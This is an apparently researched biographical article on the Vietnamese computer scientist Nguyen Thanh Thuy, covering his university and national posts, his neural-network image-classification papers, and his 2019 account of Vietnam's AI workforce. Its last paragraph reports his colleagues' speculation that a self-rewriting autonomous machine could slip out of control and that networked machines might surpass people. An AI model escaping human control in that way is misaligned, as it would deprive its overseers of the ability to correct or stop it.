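# The career of the Vietnamese computer scientist Nguyen Thanh Thuy

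## Education, university posts and national offices

Nguyen Thanh Thuy (Nguyễn Thanh Thủy) is a Vietnamese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. He has published on neural networks and image classification. He earned both his degrees at one engineering university in Hanoi, became vice rector of another in 2011 and later headed its AI laboratory. Outside the university, he has chaired the national council that assesses candidates for professorships in information technology, chaired an association of the country's computing faculties, and been deputy head of a state research programme. He also sat on the board that drafted Vietnam's 2021 national AI strategy.

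### Training and early career

Nguyen Thanh Thuy earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science in 1987, both from Hanoi University of Technology, according to MECS Press' *Nguyen Thanh Thuy*, a short, undated biography on the journal publisher's website. The university opened in 1956 as an engineering school and by 2019 offered a degree in data science and AI. It has used the English name Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST) since 2010.

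Studying mathematics first was probably an ordinary way into computing. Vietnam still had only about ten IT departments in the early 1990s, according to *FISU*, a UET news item on the founding of the association of computing faculties that Thuy later led.

In a September 2019 interview, Diễn đàn Khoa học và Công nghệ's *GS.TS Nguyễn Thanh Thủy* (2019), Thuy dated the first teaching of AI in Vietnam, and the first attempts at research, to the early 1970s. The usual term then was *trí khôn nhân tạo*, roughly "artificial wits", rather than today's *trí tuệ nhân tạo*, "artificial intelligence". The journal's complimentary introduction calls him one of the first scientists in Vietnam to research and teach AI, but he finished his first degree in 1982, about a decade after the first courses. The description is more accurate if "first" includes the people who made a whole career of the subject early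 on.

The interviewer put his experience of teaching and research in AI at more than 30 years, which means he started by 1989 at the latest, within a couple of years of his doctorate. No dated source establishes what posts he held between 1987 and 2011, at HUST or anywhere else, though he is known to have become a professor in 2010.

### Vice rector and laboratory head at UET

The next dated post is at the University of Engineering and Technology (UET), a member university of Vietnam National University, Hanoi (VNU). VNU is a group of universities, institutes and faculties under one leadership, with a high degree of autonomy from the ministries. It traces its origins to the old Hanoi University, and several of its members, including UET, teach computing.

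In the late 1990s VNU wanted to add technology to its range of subjects. A new university needed a decision by the prime minister, which took a long time, but VNU's own council could create a faculty with separate legal standing and nearly as much freedom as a university. So on 18 October 1999 VNU took the IT faculty and the electronics and telecommunications faculty out of its University of Science and merged them into a Faculty of Technology, the first of its kind in the country. On 25 May 2004 the prime minister turned that faculty, together with a VNU training centre for mechanics, into UET. The founding rector, Nguyễn Văn Hiệu, wanted a small research university with IT at its centre, and UET kept its undergraduate numbers down while graduate teaching grew.

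UET's strategy for the years to 2010 named four research directions under the acronym GRIN: genomics, robotics, information and nanotechnology. Genomics required a biology faculty, but UET did not open one in its first decade. It merged its molecular biology centre into another faculty in 2007, and the next leadership postponed the biology faculty again.

Thuy joined UET's leadership in June 2011, according to *Trường ĐHCN* (2017), a yearbook that the university compiled for its anniversaries in 2014. It lists him among the vice rectors with the title of professor. The post also helps to identify him, because his name is common and English-language pages drop the tone marks that help to distinguish similar names (the yearbook's gallery of leaders also includes a Professor Nguyễn Phú Thùy). The publisher's biography and the 2019 interview both mention a vice rectorship at UET, so we can take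 both to be about the same man.

Thuy probably came to UET from elsewhere in 2011, rather than already teaching there. Staff tables in the university's yearbook show one full professor among its permanent lecturers in 2010 and two in 2011. He also supervised none of the 18 people who had earned doctorates at UET by May 2014, nearly all of whom had enrolled in 2009 or earlier. But the staff tables don't include names, and the number of professors could have risen that year for another reason.

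He was one of three vice rectors at first, alongside Nguyễn Đình Đức and Nguyễn Việt Hà, under the rector Nguyễn Ngọc Bình. Hà took over as rector in October 2014. The university that they ran was small, with 102 permanent lecturers in 2011, of whom 71 had doctorates, and it was publishing more each year:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in international journals | 31 | 38 | 36 | 66 |
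| All journal and conference papers | 106 | 139 | 204 | 206 |
| Papers per permanent lecturer | 1.05 | 1.36 | 1.98 | 1.94 |

The total had risen every year since 2004, when it was nine, so the increase should not be credited to one vice rector. A good part of the 2012 jump came from international conference papers, which rose from 75 to 132 in a year and then fell to 100. The 2013 rise in international journal papers is the more solid gain.

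The leadership also tried organising research differently. In a traditional Vietnamese faculty, the basic unit is the department, which manages degree programmes as well as research. UET set up laboratories within its faculties that did research and helped with some teaching but managed no programmes. UET judged that the laboratories concentrated on research as intended, but acknowledged that departments and laboratories had trouble coordinating their teaching and that the arrangements for sharing space, equipment and staff were inadequate. In late 2013 the university added an information security laboratory on the same model.

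The AI laboratory that Thuy later headed ranked above these, at least in title. *Diễn đàn Khoa học và Công nghệ* described it in 2019 as a *phòng thí nghiệm mục tiêu* ("target laboratory"), a label UET used for laboratories that answered to the university and not to a faculty. UET had created one for smart integrated systems in 2006 and another for micro- and nanotechnology in 2008, each to receive and carry out a particular investment project. Those two are the only target laboratories in the university's 2014 organisation chart. The AI laboratory must therefore have been created later or have grown out of an existing one under a new name, and Thuy headed it at some point between 2014 and 2019.

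His vice rectorship ended in the same period. The 2014 yearbook lists him as vice rector, and by September 2019 he had left the post. The MECS Press biography, which describes him as vice rector "now", must date from before he left.

### The IT Professor Council

In 2019 Thuy was also chairman of the IT Professor Council, a post he still held in April 2023. The council matters because professor is a national title in Vietnam, whereas universities in many countries decide their own promotions. This explains the odd wording of his MECS Press biography, in which he has been "the professor of Vietnam" since 2010.

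Under the rules that the prime minister issued in 2018, a candidate goes through these steps:

1. The candidate submits a file of teaching and research to a council at a university, which checks it against the national standards and votes.
2. If the vote is favourable, the file goes up to the national council for the candidate's discipline. For information technology this is the council that Thuy chaired. Its members are specialists in the field, and they assess the scientific work and vote again.
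3. The State Council for Professorship, which covers all disciplines, reviews the results and recognises the candidates who meet the standard.
4. A university then appoints the recognised candidate as professor or associate professor.

The second step is important because specialists from outside the candidate's own institution assess the work. UET's figures for 2014 give a sense of the title's value. Of its 103 permanent lecturers, 78 had doctorates, but only two were professors and 26 were associate professors. Most lecturers with doctorates at this strong technical university had therefore either not passed the procedure or not yet tried.

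These rules applied during his documented years in the chair and may have changed since. A new Higher Education Law took effect in 2026. Lê (2026) reports in *Khái quát điểm mới trong thông tư của Nhà nước* that the education ministry had issued about 100 new documents by August of that year, more than 30 of them directly on higher education.

### The KC4.0/19-25 research programme

Thuy's third post in 2019 was in research funding. He was deputy head of KC4.0/19-25, a national programme to support the research, development and application of "industry 4.0" technologies. The term refers to the mix of AI, connected devices and automation that governments in the 2010s often called a fourth industrial revolution. The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the programme by a decision of 27 September 2018.

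The KC4.0/19-25 programme is easy to confuse with an AI plan that the ministry issued six days later, on 3 October 2018. The AI plan, which ran to 2025, had more specific goals: enough Vietnamese expertise in AI to sell products under Vietnamese brands, shared data sets in fields such as medicine, farming and banking, and a well-trained workforce with strong research groups. KC4.0/19-25 had a broader stated scope, since AI was only one of the technologies it covered.

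In practice, AI may have taken up most of the KC4.0/19-25 programme. Thuy told Diễn đàn Khoa học và Công nghệ that the ministry had allowed 17 out of 20 projects to start in 2019 and 2020, but the Vietnamese sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that the programme had 20 projects and 17 of them concerned AI, which would make it mainly an AI programme. It could also mean that there were 20 AI projects, 17 of which were allowed to start, in which case the sentence doesn't show how many projects the programme had on other subjects.

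Either way, 17 is a large number by Vietnamese standards. In the same interview he counted 40 state-level projects related to AI since 2010, in areas such as image processing, language processing and bioinformatics. If the 17 are among those 40, one programme accounted for over two fifths of the approvals in nearly a decade. If they are additional, the state was adding almost half as many again within two years. There is no record of what Thuy himself decided as deputy head, such as which proposals he backed.

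### FISU Vietnam

His best-documented office is the chairmanship of FISU Vietnam, an association of faculties, institutes, schools and universities that teach information and communication technology (ICT). FISU Vietnam is a branch of the Vietnam Informatics Association, the national body for the profession, and follows that association's rules.

UET's Faculty of Information Technology hosted the founding congress on 6 April 2018. The news item names Thuy as president for the 2018–2021 term but gives only the day and month of the congress, so the year is inferred from the term. About 100 delegates from research and teaching units attended, along with Nguyễn Thành Hưng, a deputy minister of information and communications. Getting from the first idea to the congress had taken more than nine years.

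Hưng's reason for having such a body was that some 250 universities and colleges in Vietnam were teaching IT by then, the quality of their students was uneven, and the schools had weak links with one another. Few of them could have been teaching it for long, since there were only about ten departments in the early 1990s.

Thuy described FISU as a place for its members to meet, share experience of training and research, and "have a common voice in ICT development, teaching and research activities". UET quotes him as saying that the association's tasks were to help with curricula, keep teachers up to date with new technology, organise conferences, build specialised certificates that would meet regional and international standards, and put schools in touch with companies. At the congress, Nguyễn Long, secretary general of the Informatics Association, hoped FISU would advise on planning for the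 IT industry. Nguyễn Hữu Đức, a former rector of UET who was by then deputy director of VNU, wanted it to bring a start-up spirit to every school.

FISU had no power over its members. It could recommend a curriculum but not impose one, and its usefulness to each member depended on what the others were willing to share. Regional branches were one way to address this. On 18 February 2023 Thuy attended, as president, the conference that set up a branch for the Mekong Delta (Can Tho University, *The conference to establish the Association of Faculties*, 2023). A branch for central Vietnam and the Central Highlands was already operating by then, with plans to share resources, exchange students and do joint research.

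The first term was due to end in 2021, but the second national congress did not meet until 7 April 2023, and Thuy remained president in the meantime. Nearly 200 delegates attended, about twice as many as at the founding. The Vietnam–Korea University of Information and Communication Technology in Da Nang (VKU, 2023) reported that the congress elected an executive committee of 28 and made Thuy chairman for 2023–2028. VKU had an interest in the news because its rector, Huỳnh Công Pháp, became one of the vice chairmen.

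The report introduces Thuy as chairman of the IT Professor Council, which confirms that he is the man from the 2019 interview. In 2023 he therefore led both FISU, the association of the faculties that employ Vietnam's computer scientists, and the council that judged which of them were qualified to be professors. This overlap is perhaps not surprising in a field with few full professors. His FISU term runs until 2028, but no later source confirms that he still holds either post.

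## Research on neural networks and image classification

Thirteen papers from 2012 to 2022 can be identified as Thuy's. Most are about image classification, in which a program decides which of several classes a picture belongs to. He wrote nine of them with Le Hoang Thai of the University of Science, Tran Son Hai of the University of Pedagogy, or both. Le and Tran are computer scientists in Ho Chi Minh City, and Tran was also Thuy's doctoral student. Thuy's name usually comes last, as a supervisor's often does, so his co-authors probably did most of the detailed work.

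### Neural networks combined by a support vector machine

Le, Tran and Nguyen (2012), in *Image Classification using Support Vector Machine and Artificial Neural Network*, split the task into three steps. (The "Nguyen" is Thuy, since Vietnamese family names come first.)

1. The program divides the image into sub-images, according to features of the image.
2. A neural network classifies each sub-image.
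3. A support vector machine takes all the networks' results together and produces the final answer.

A support vector machine (SVM) treats each example as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The training examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. Programmers combine several SVMs to handle more than two classes.

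A small example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. Suppose the program has to tell the Roman numeral V from X, and it cuts the image into a top half and a bottom half. The first network processes the top half, which looks much the same in both numerals, so its scores are unreliable. Given a V, it gives X a score of 0.8. The second network processes the more informative bottom half and gives X only 0.3. The plain average is 0.55, which would wrongly make the answer X. But the SVM has been trained to count the bottom half more heavily. It adds the first score to three times the second and answers X if the total is above 2. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the answer is V.

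The model reached 86% on Roman numerals. Le and Tran call this the "precision rate" in their abstract, probably meaning the share of images classified correctly. That isn't high for printed or handwritten symbols. An ordinary SVM reached 98.3% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Nâng cao hiệu năng các phương pháp phân loại đối tượng* (Phạm, 2020), a doctoral thesis that Thuy co-supervised. The images differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. The 86% also doesn't show whether the combining step helped. That requires testing a single network and a plain average on the same images, as the group did for other material in 2018.

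### Facial expressions

Thuy's co-authors had already worked on faces without him. Le, Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *A Facial Expression Classification System Integrating Canny, Principal Component Analysis*, found the edges in a photograph, compressed the result and passed it to a neural network. (That Nguyen is Nguyen Do Thai Nguyen.)

With Thuy, Tran and Le changed both the features and the classifier in *Facial Expression Classification Using Artificial Neural Network and K-Nearest Neighbor* (Tran, Le and Nguyen, 2015). They sorted faces into anger, fear, surprise, sadness, happiness, disgust and neutral. They extracted facial features with independent component analysis, which describes each face as a mixture of basic patterns that vary as independently of one another as possible. Each face is then represented by the amount of each pattern instead of by thousands of pixels.

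The model pairs a neural network with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier stores labelled examples, finds the k examples most similar to a new case and picks the most common label among them. If k is 5 and three of the five closest faces are labelled "happy", it labels the new face "happy". In the 2015 model, this classifier used ratios, presumably between distances on the face.

Tran and colleagues reported 92.38% accuracy on JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing seven expressions. It is unclear how they separated training images from test images, but if they ran one test on at most 213 images, the score must be either 97 correct out of 105 or 194 out of 210. A test of 105 images would mean 15 per expression, with about half the set left for training. A test of 210 would mean 30 per expression, so they would have had to repeat the training and testing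 on different parts of the set, or else test the model on images it was trained on.

Even on the first reading, the sample is small. With 97 right out of 105, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 96%, so a rival method that scored 90% could be just as good. How the photographs were divided between training and testing also matters, because JAFFE has about three very similar photographs of each woman for each expression. If the same woman appears in both sets, a nearest-neighbour classifier can succeed by matching her to another photograph of herself. Testing on women absent from the training set would be much harder.

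The result shows that the method can separate posed expressions in a small, uniform set. It gives little evidence of how well the method would work on men, other populations or the fleeting expressions of ordinary life. This weakness is common. *Facial Expression Recognition using Hybrid Texture* describes a substantial drop in performance when systems trained and tested on one benchmark are used in practical settings.

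### The move to deep learning

The 2012 paper appeared in May, a few months before Alex Krizhevsky changed the field by winning the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a convolutional neural network. His network cut the error rate from 26% to 15%, according to *Mạng neuron tích chập*, lecture slides from MICA in Hanoi. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image and learns the filters from examples, so researchers no longer had to choose features such as edges or facial ratios beforehand.

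Thuy's group took some years to follow others in adopting convolutional networks. It published work on classifying flower images with several SVMs in 2012 and burns with a single SVM in 2017. By 2018 it was using convolutional networks within its older design. In *Phân lớp ảnh dựa trên tổ hợp đa đặc trưng*, Trần, Lê and Nguyễn (2018) again gave different parts of an image to different networks and combined the outputs with another trained classifier.

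The group used three networks to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal: one for both lungs, one for the left and one for the right. The data were 400 images from An Bình Hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, half for training and half for testing. A trained combination of the three networks did better than a plain average of them, which did better than a single network. The plain average also marked many abnormal images as normal, the error doctors most want to avoid. The comparison favours the group's design, evidence that the 86% figure alone could not provide. However, the test was small, with each image counting for half a percentage point, and all the images came from one hospital.

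A second application detected advertisements on web pages, so that advertisers and publishers could check that ads ran as agreed. It used four networks, one each for the whole page, its top, its right side and its bottom. The combined model scored 90.42% on screenshots from an American news site and 90.28% on 2,000 screenshots from the Vietnamese newspaper *Tiền Phong*. Single networks were less consistent, and one did well on the Vietnamese pages but badly on the American ones.

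One part of the 2018 design is less convincing. Before the final combination, a "transform module" is meant to capture how the classifiers' outputs relate to one another. The outputs form a table, with a row for each classifier and a column for each class. After scaling each row to add up to 1, the module replaces every entry with the largest value of

exp(−2(l² + k²)) × (another entry, or the entry itself),

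where l and k are the distances between the two entries in rows and columns. An entry's own weight is 1, and a direct neighbour's is about 0.14. An entry therefore changes only if a neighbour is more than seven times as large: 0.1 beside 0.9 becomes 0.12, while 0.2 beside 0.8 stays as it is. The weights also depend on the order in which the programmer listed the classifiers and classes, and the data have no part in setting them. Trần and colleagues found that the module improved accuracy on the X-rays, but with effects this slight and 200 test images, chance could account for the gain.

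Other researchers in Hanoi also adopted deep networks. Duong (2021), in *A Facial Expressions Recognition Method Using Residual Network Architecture*, used a deep convolutional network to recognise students' expressions during online lessons. Thuy's group had used independent component analysis and nearest neighbours for the same task six years earlier.

### Lung nodules and attention

The group's next medical subject was lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Programs usually look for them in computed tomography (CT) scans in two stages, first marking every spot that might be a nodule and then removing the false alarms. Lai, Le and Nguyen (2022) worked on the second stage, using LUNA16, a public collection of 888 scans. They presented the paper, *Binary Classification for Lung Nodule Based on Channel Attention Mechanism*, in October 2021.

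Their network adds an attention mechanism, a component that gives some of the information passing through a network more weight than the rest. They used a type called a squeeze-and-excitation block. A convolutional layer produces a stack of "feature maps", each recording where one filter found its pattern. The block averages each map down to one number, feeds these numbers through a small network to get a weight for each map, and multiplies the maps by their weights. If round shapes matter for a particular image and straight lines don't, the maps for round shapes get larger weights. *Detection of Lung Nodules on CT Images*, which covers a very similar network, describes placing such a block after every convolutional layer because typical networks take too little account of the particular image's characteristics.

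False alarms far outnumber real nodules among the candidates in LUNA16, so a program that labelled every candidate "no nodule" would be right nearly every time but medically useless. Lai and colleagues added positive examples, though no new patients, by generating extra images and rotating images through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

They trained the network on each of two image patch sizes, 50 × 50 and 100 × 100, and tested it on both. Testing on a different size from the one used in training is harder, because the patches are framed differently from those the network learned on. The abstract calls the model "feasible" but gives no accuracy figure. In 2022 the same three authors added an attention mechanism to a ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. No accuracy figure is established for that paper either, so neither paper supports a claim that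 the group's networks beat others on LUNA16.

Later systems use more of the scan. *AttentNet* (2024) handles both stages, finding candidate nodules and rejecting false alarms, with three-dimensional attention blocks. The third dimension helps because a blood vessel can look like a nodule in a single slice, but it continues through the neighbouring slices while a nodule soon ends.

Transformers, the networks behind today's large AI models, have since come to use attention throughout, rather than as an addition to convolutional networks. General models of this kind can read a Roman numeral or describe a facial expression in a photograph without special training for either task, so the designs of 2012 and 2015 are now mainly of historical interest.

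### Doctoral students

Thuy has two documented doctoral students, both of whom he co-supervised. One, Tran Son Hai, wrote his thesis at the University of Information Technology in Ho Chi Minh City, co-supervised by Le Hoang Thai. *Xây dựng, phát triển mô hình phân lớp tổ hợp* treats the 2012 and 2015 models as two cases of one design, in which a final layer merges the results of separate classifiers. The thesis then replaces hand-made features with convolutional networks to classify burns, advertisements and X-rays.

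Phạm Quốc Thắng's thesis, at UET in 2020, is about speed. Nguyễn Đức Dũng was the co-supervisor. An SVM of the type Phạm studied has to compare each new image with all its support vectors, and for the MNIST digits there were 11,554. An existing method repeatedly merges two support vectors into one, then adjusts those that remain to keep the boundary close to the original. Phạm's version adjusts one randomly chosen vector at a time instead of all of them. On four data sets it took about a fifth of the time to simplify the SVM to half its size, with almost no loss of accuracy. How far one can shrink the SVM depends on the task:

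| Share of support vectors kept | Accuracy on MNIST digits | Accuracy on letters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.31% | 97.04% |
| 50% | 98.27% | 97.02% |
| 25% | 98.21% | 96.68% |
| 10% | 97.98% | 87.98% |
| 5% | 97.60% | 71.40% |

When the number of vectors is reduced twentyfold, accuracy holds up on digits but not on letters. On letters, the new version loses more accuracy than the older, slower method, which still reaches 80.86% with 5% of the vectors.

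Phạm also sped up the relevance vector machine, a probabilistic method that needs few stored vectors but trains slowly. Training it on random batches and keeping the most useful vectors from each made it about 16 times faster and slightly more accurate on a set of postal digits.

The thesis shows that SVMs by then added little to convolutional networks. On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, a convolutional network scored 96.32% alone and 97.06% when an SVM replaced its last layer.

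### Which papers are his

Nguyen is the most common family name in Vietnam, and databases often reverse the order of Vietnamese names. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 papers from 1999 to 2022 under the reversed name Thuy Thanh Nguyen. Six of these, including a 2021 paper on finding the highlights of football matches, are safely Nguyen Thanh Thuy's because Le Hoang Thai or Tran Son Hai co-wrote them.

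The other eight cover Vietnamese text processing, business process models, computer viruses and an expert system for judging the taste of food. Some may well be his, and the 1999 food paper dates from years when his posts are unknown. But no affiliation or co-author links them to him, so they don't count towards the thirteen.

The dblp page is also incomplete. It lacks the 2012 and 2015 papers described above. Both give his affiliation as "University of Technology, Ha Noi City", which could be mistaken for the old English name of HUST, but MECS Press lists them with his UET post and university e-mail address. The page also omits the 2018 paper on X-rays and advertisements and four papers from 2017 and 2018 that Phạm wrote with a "Nguyen T.T.", almost certainly the supervisor.

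His MECS Press profile lists swarm intelligence first among his interests. In these methods, many simple candidate solutions improve by reacting to one another, somewhat like ants finding a short path to food. None of the thirteen papers is about swarm intelligence, and none dates from 2023 or later. However, dblp's list, last updated in October 2024, has gaps, so the lack of recent papers is weak evidence that he has stopped publishing.

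## His 2019 account of Vietnam's AI workforce

Thuy gave his fullest public account of AI in Vietnam in an August 2019 interview during AI4VN, the national AI event. The Ministry of Science and Technology had held the first AI4VN a year earlier as a workshop for nearly 100 scientists and other specialists, according to *Bài toán AI cho thế giới và Việt Nam* (2018). The interviewer for Diễn đàn Khoa học và Công nghệ told him that many experts at such events saw people as the core factor in whether Vietnam would succeed in AI. Thuy agreed and added that this was true of any high technology. The claim is hard to dispute when put so broadly, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend on people, data or computers. His claims about which people Vietnam lacked, and how badly, are easier to test.

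### Vietnam's position in 2019

Between 1996 and 2016 Vietnam ranked fifth of the ten Southeast Asian countries for AI papers in Web of Science and fourth in Scopus, two databases of scientific publications. It ranked first for the share of its Scopus papers that were on AI. Thuy saw this as a sign of effort in a country much poorer than the region's leading economies. He also pointed to the 40 state-level AI projects since 2010 and to products already in use, such as an automated phone line from the telecoms group Viettel that answered questions about public services in Hanoi.

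*Trí tuệ nhân tạo trong thời đại số*, an undated overview that Thuy wrote with three UET colleagues, probably in 2018, gives the numbers behind the Scopus rankings. Of Vietnam's 35,445 papers, 1,104 (3.1%) were on AI, or about 53 a year. The overview compares the shares of only the six countries that published most, and a high share can also come from publishing little in other subjects. First place therefore shows that Vietnamese researchers favoured AI, but not that they were strong in it.

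Thuy was frank about the weaknesses, of which he listed four:

1. Vietnam had almost no papers at the leading AI conferences, and its total output was far behind that of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.
2. Companies earned little directly from AI.
3. It was unclear how AI would drive the economy through digital government and the wider move to digital technology.
4. The country had no national AI strategy. (It adopted one in 2021.)

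The lack of conference papers is compatible with fourth place in Scopus, because Scopus covers thousands of journals and proceedings of very uneven quality, while the leading AI conferences reject most submissions.

### Three levels of staff

Thuy divided the AI workforce by the difficulty of the work:

| Level | Work | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Find and analyse practical problems, then design or choose an AI solution | Postgraduate degrees and experience |
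| Data and knowledge engineers | Combine existing solutions and build whole systems | Specialist study of AI, data science and machine learning |
| Technicians | Write programs, run machine-learning models, analyse data and evaluate the results | Short courses, online study, public lectures and summer schools |

He also wanted double degrees, second degrees and retraining to bring people from other careers into the upper two levels. Technicians could learn fairly quickly. Experts were the scarcest, and companies wanted them too, so universities had to share their staff with business. This makes the shortage harder to fix, because the people companies hire away could often have taught the next group.

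He estimated that Vietnam had up to about 200 people with doctorates in AI, data science, machine learning and related subjects. He thought there was almost no gap between Vietnam and Japan or South Korea if Vietnamese people working abroad were also counted. He gave no figures for this, and it looks doubtful. Nguyễn and colleagues had themselves described a South Korean plan to recruit and train 1,370 high-level AI staff by 2022, nearly seven times Thuy's total for doctorates in Vietnam. Vietnamese specialists working abroad also do not fill jobs in Vietnam, although Thuy hoped to draw them into joint work.

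He reported that Vietnam's AI workforce met only a tenth of market demand, citing unspecified assessments, but he gave no headcount for either supply or demand. He hoped that a new alliance of AI organisations, launched at the same event, would help to count and forecast the staff the country needed, which suggests that nobody had yet done so properly.

"Demand" is ambiguous here too. Thuy and his colleagues reported in their overview that many Vietnamese companies were not yet investing in AI, judging by conversations at a conference in May 2018. If companies were spending little on AI and earning little from it, they can hardly have had nine vacancies for every person in work. Perhaps the figure measured how many people they would need to carry out their plans. Or the shortage may itself have kept spending and revenue low, as his argument implies. But he also mentioned that shared data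 hardly existed and that computing facilities were poorly coordinated, and either problem could have held companies back even if they had enough staff.

He also gave figures that month for high-tech workers in general. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI, 2019) quoted him as telling a conference on 16 August that he expected Vietnam to need 350,000 such workers in 2020 and to be 70,000 to 90,000 short. The conference was probably AI4VN, which VOV's *Hanoi to host National Festival for Artificial Intelligence 2019 in mid-August* (2019) had announced for 15 and 16 August. On those numbers, supply would cover 74–80% of demand, a much smaller shortage in relative terms than the one he saw in AI.

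Thuy also cited Google Brain, then an AI research team at Google, as saying that the world needed one million AI engineers and had about 10,000 people able to lead serious new projects. These numbers describe different groups, since most engineers never lead a project. *Bài toán AI cho thế giới và Việt Nam* had given the same two numbers a year earlier, in a passage on the views of Google Brain's Lê Viết Quốc, but for Vietnam alone. The worldwide version is more believable, because Vietnam can't have had 10,000 very highly skilled AI workers if it had only 200 relevant doctorates.

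### The three-person team

Thuy recommended a team of three to build an AI application: a specialist in the field concerned, a data and knowledge engineer, and a programmer. He didn't work through an example, but such a team might build a system that shows a hospital's doctors the most worrying chest X-rays first.

1. The radiologist defines the task, collects past X-rays and labels each one normal or abnormal. She also knows things that the image files don't show. If nurses use a portable machine for the sickest patients, for instance, a program may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease.
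2. The engineer chooses a model, makes sure that no patient's images appear in both the training and the test sets, and checks the results separately for each machine.
3. The programmer writes the software, connects it to the hospital's image archive and runs the tests.

Suppose they test it on 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 are abnormal. At one setting the program misses 40 of the abnormal images and wrongly flags 20 normal ones, for an accuracy of 94%. At a more cautious setting it misses only 5 but wrongly flags 145, so accuracy falls to 85%. A programmer working alone might well keep the 94% version. The radiologist would prefer the cautious one, because she can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but a patient could die from a missed tumour. Thuy's group had met this problem in its 2018 work on chest X-rays.

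The model suited the companies he most wanted to help, Vietnam's roughly 500,000 small and medium-sized businesses. Few could support a research department, but some could spare one person who knew the business and hire or borrow the other two.

### Later counts

Three later reports give figures that can be compared with his. People's Army Newspaper quoted Nguyen Xuan Hoai, director of UET's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, more than two years after the 2021 strategy. VietnamPlus covered the shortage in August 2025, and Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nhân lực AI* reported experts' estimates from a conference that year.

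| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of demand met (2019) | Thuy, from unspecified assessments | AI staff at all levels |
| One tenth of yearly hiring needs met | Nguyen Xuan Hoai | AI jobs |
| 300 people (2025) | Google | AI "experts" |
| 1.5 million people, about 500,000 of them trained engineers (2025) | Conference experts | The whole IT workforce |
| 150,000–200,000 people short (2025) | Conference experts | The whole IT workforce, including AI |

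Thuy's 2019 estimate of about 200 people with doctorates and Google's figure of 300 experts both suggest that the top level is tiny. They don't show that it grew by half, because Google's "experts" need not have doctorates and many people with doctorates may not meet Google's standard.

Hoai's figure of a tenth matches Thuy's but is hard to reconcile with Hoai's other figures. He said that about 30% of 55,000 IT graduates worked in AI, which is 16,500 people. If they filled a tenth of one year's needs, employers wanted 165,000 new AI workers and could not fill about 148,500 of the jobs. That is at least three quarters of the reported shortfall for the entire IT industry, which was also short of programmers and security staff. Both men worked at UET, so "a tenth" may be a rule of thumb that circulated there rather than two separate counts.

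The shortage in IT as a whole was milder. The workforce was 1.5 million and the shortfall was 150,000 to 200,000, so employers had about nine in ten of the people they wanted.

The forecasts suggest a widening gap between demand and supply. VietnamPlus quoted an official of VINASA, the software industry's association, who expected demand for AI staff to rise by 74% between 2025 and 2030. VINASA's members would benefit from a larger supply of graduates, so the estimate isn't disinterested. But Nguyen Van Vu, a computer scientist at a university in Ho Chi Minh City, also thought that demand was growing faster than supply. He put growth in demand at 10–25% a year and growth in university enrolment at 5–10%. If demand grew by 25% a year and enrolment by 5%, demand would triple in five years while enrolment would rise by only 28%.

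New training has been small compared with the reported shortage of IT workers. The Vietnam AI Academy, which HUST set up with the chipmaker NVIDIA and a government innovation centre, planned to train 16,000 to 18,000 people in its first three years, about a tenth of the shortfall reported for a single year.

In 2026 the government took up the problem, and Thuy's view on the importance of people, at least, became official policy. By June many universities were opening degrees in AI and related subjects, which Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Mở ngành AI mới chỉ là bước khởi đầu* (2026) welcomed as only a first step. On 11 August Deputy Prime Minister Lê Tiến Châu approved a national programme to develop the AI workforce to 2030, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Phát triển nhân lực trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). On 3 December he chaired a meeting on how to carry out AI training, as Báo Điện tử Chính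 phủ's *Triển khai chương trình đào tạo nhân lực AI đồng bộ* (2026) reported.

### Whether Vietnam still needs many technicians

Thuy described all three levels as short of staff and wanted mass courses for the lowest, but he never said how many technicians Vietnam needed. AI can now do much of the work he assigned to technicians. At AI4VN on 5 November 2026, Bùi Thế Duy, the director of VNU, described a contest in which students used AI to build a piece of software on stage in 20 minutes. According to VnExpress' *AI4VN truyền cảm hứng theo đuổi khoa học công nghệ* (2026), he said the same job could once have taken weeks, and he thought this raised questions for universities and companies about how they train people.

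Cheaper software might lead companies to order more of it, but orders would have to rise enormously to keep as many programmers in work. Suppose one in ten of Vietnam's 500,000 smaller businesses wants an AI application each year. If each application takes a programmer 12 weeks, the country needs about 12,500 programmers. If AI cuts the work to one week, it needs about 1,000. To keep all 12,500 busy, businesses would then have to order 600,000 applications a year, more than one per business.

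The engineers could be replaced too, since a system that can write the hospital's software can also suggest a model and a fair way to test it. The radiologist's part is harder to replace because much of it depends on knowing how her hospital works.

Some evidence, however, supports training on a large scale. The AI researcher Luong Minh Thang told VietNamNet that he wanted to help train hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese AI engineers by 2030. They would apply AI inside businesses, and he expected judgment to matter more than memorisation. Those jobs are closer to Thuy's upper two levels than to his technicians. The contestants at AI4VN were also students, so their success doesn't show that people with no training could have done the same.

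Another argument for training technicians is that experts need experience, and most people get it in junior jobs. If companies stop hiring beginners because AI is cheaper, they may have even fewer experts to hire in ten years. That justifies keeping some junior posts for training, but not mass courses in routine programming. On balance, his case for training technicians is much weaker than in 2019, while his case for training experts has held up. The short courses would probably do more good now if they taught doctors, farmers and accountants to direct and check AI in their own work.

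### Risk, ethics and later speeches

Thuy did not discuss AI's risks or ethics in the 2019 interview, but he had already done so in the overview with his UET colleagues, which named two main challenges. The first was inequality, since more income goes to the owners of machines as machines do more of the work. The second was a potential threat to human survival. Thuy and his colleagues argued that an autonomous machine would need to rewrite its own code to cope with new situations. If errors in that code got out of hand, the machine could lose control of itself and act like "a new intelligent species", and connected machines might together become more intelligent than people.

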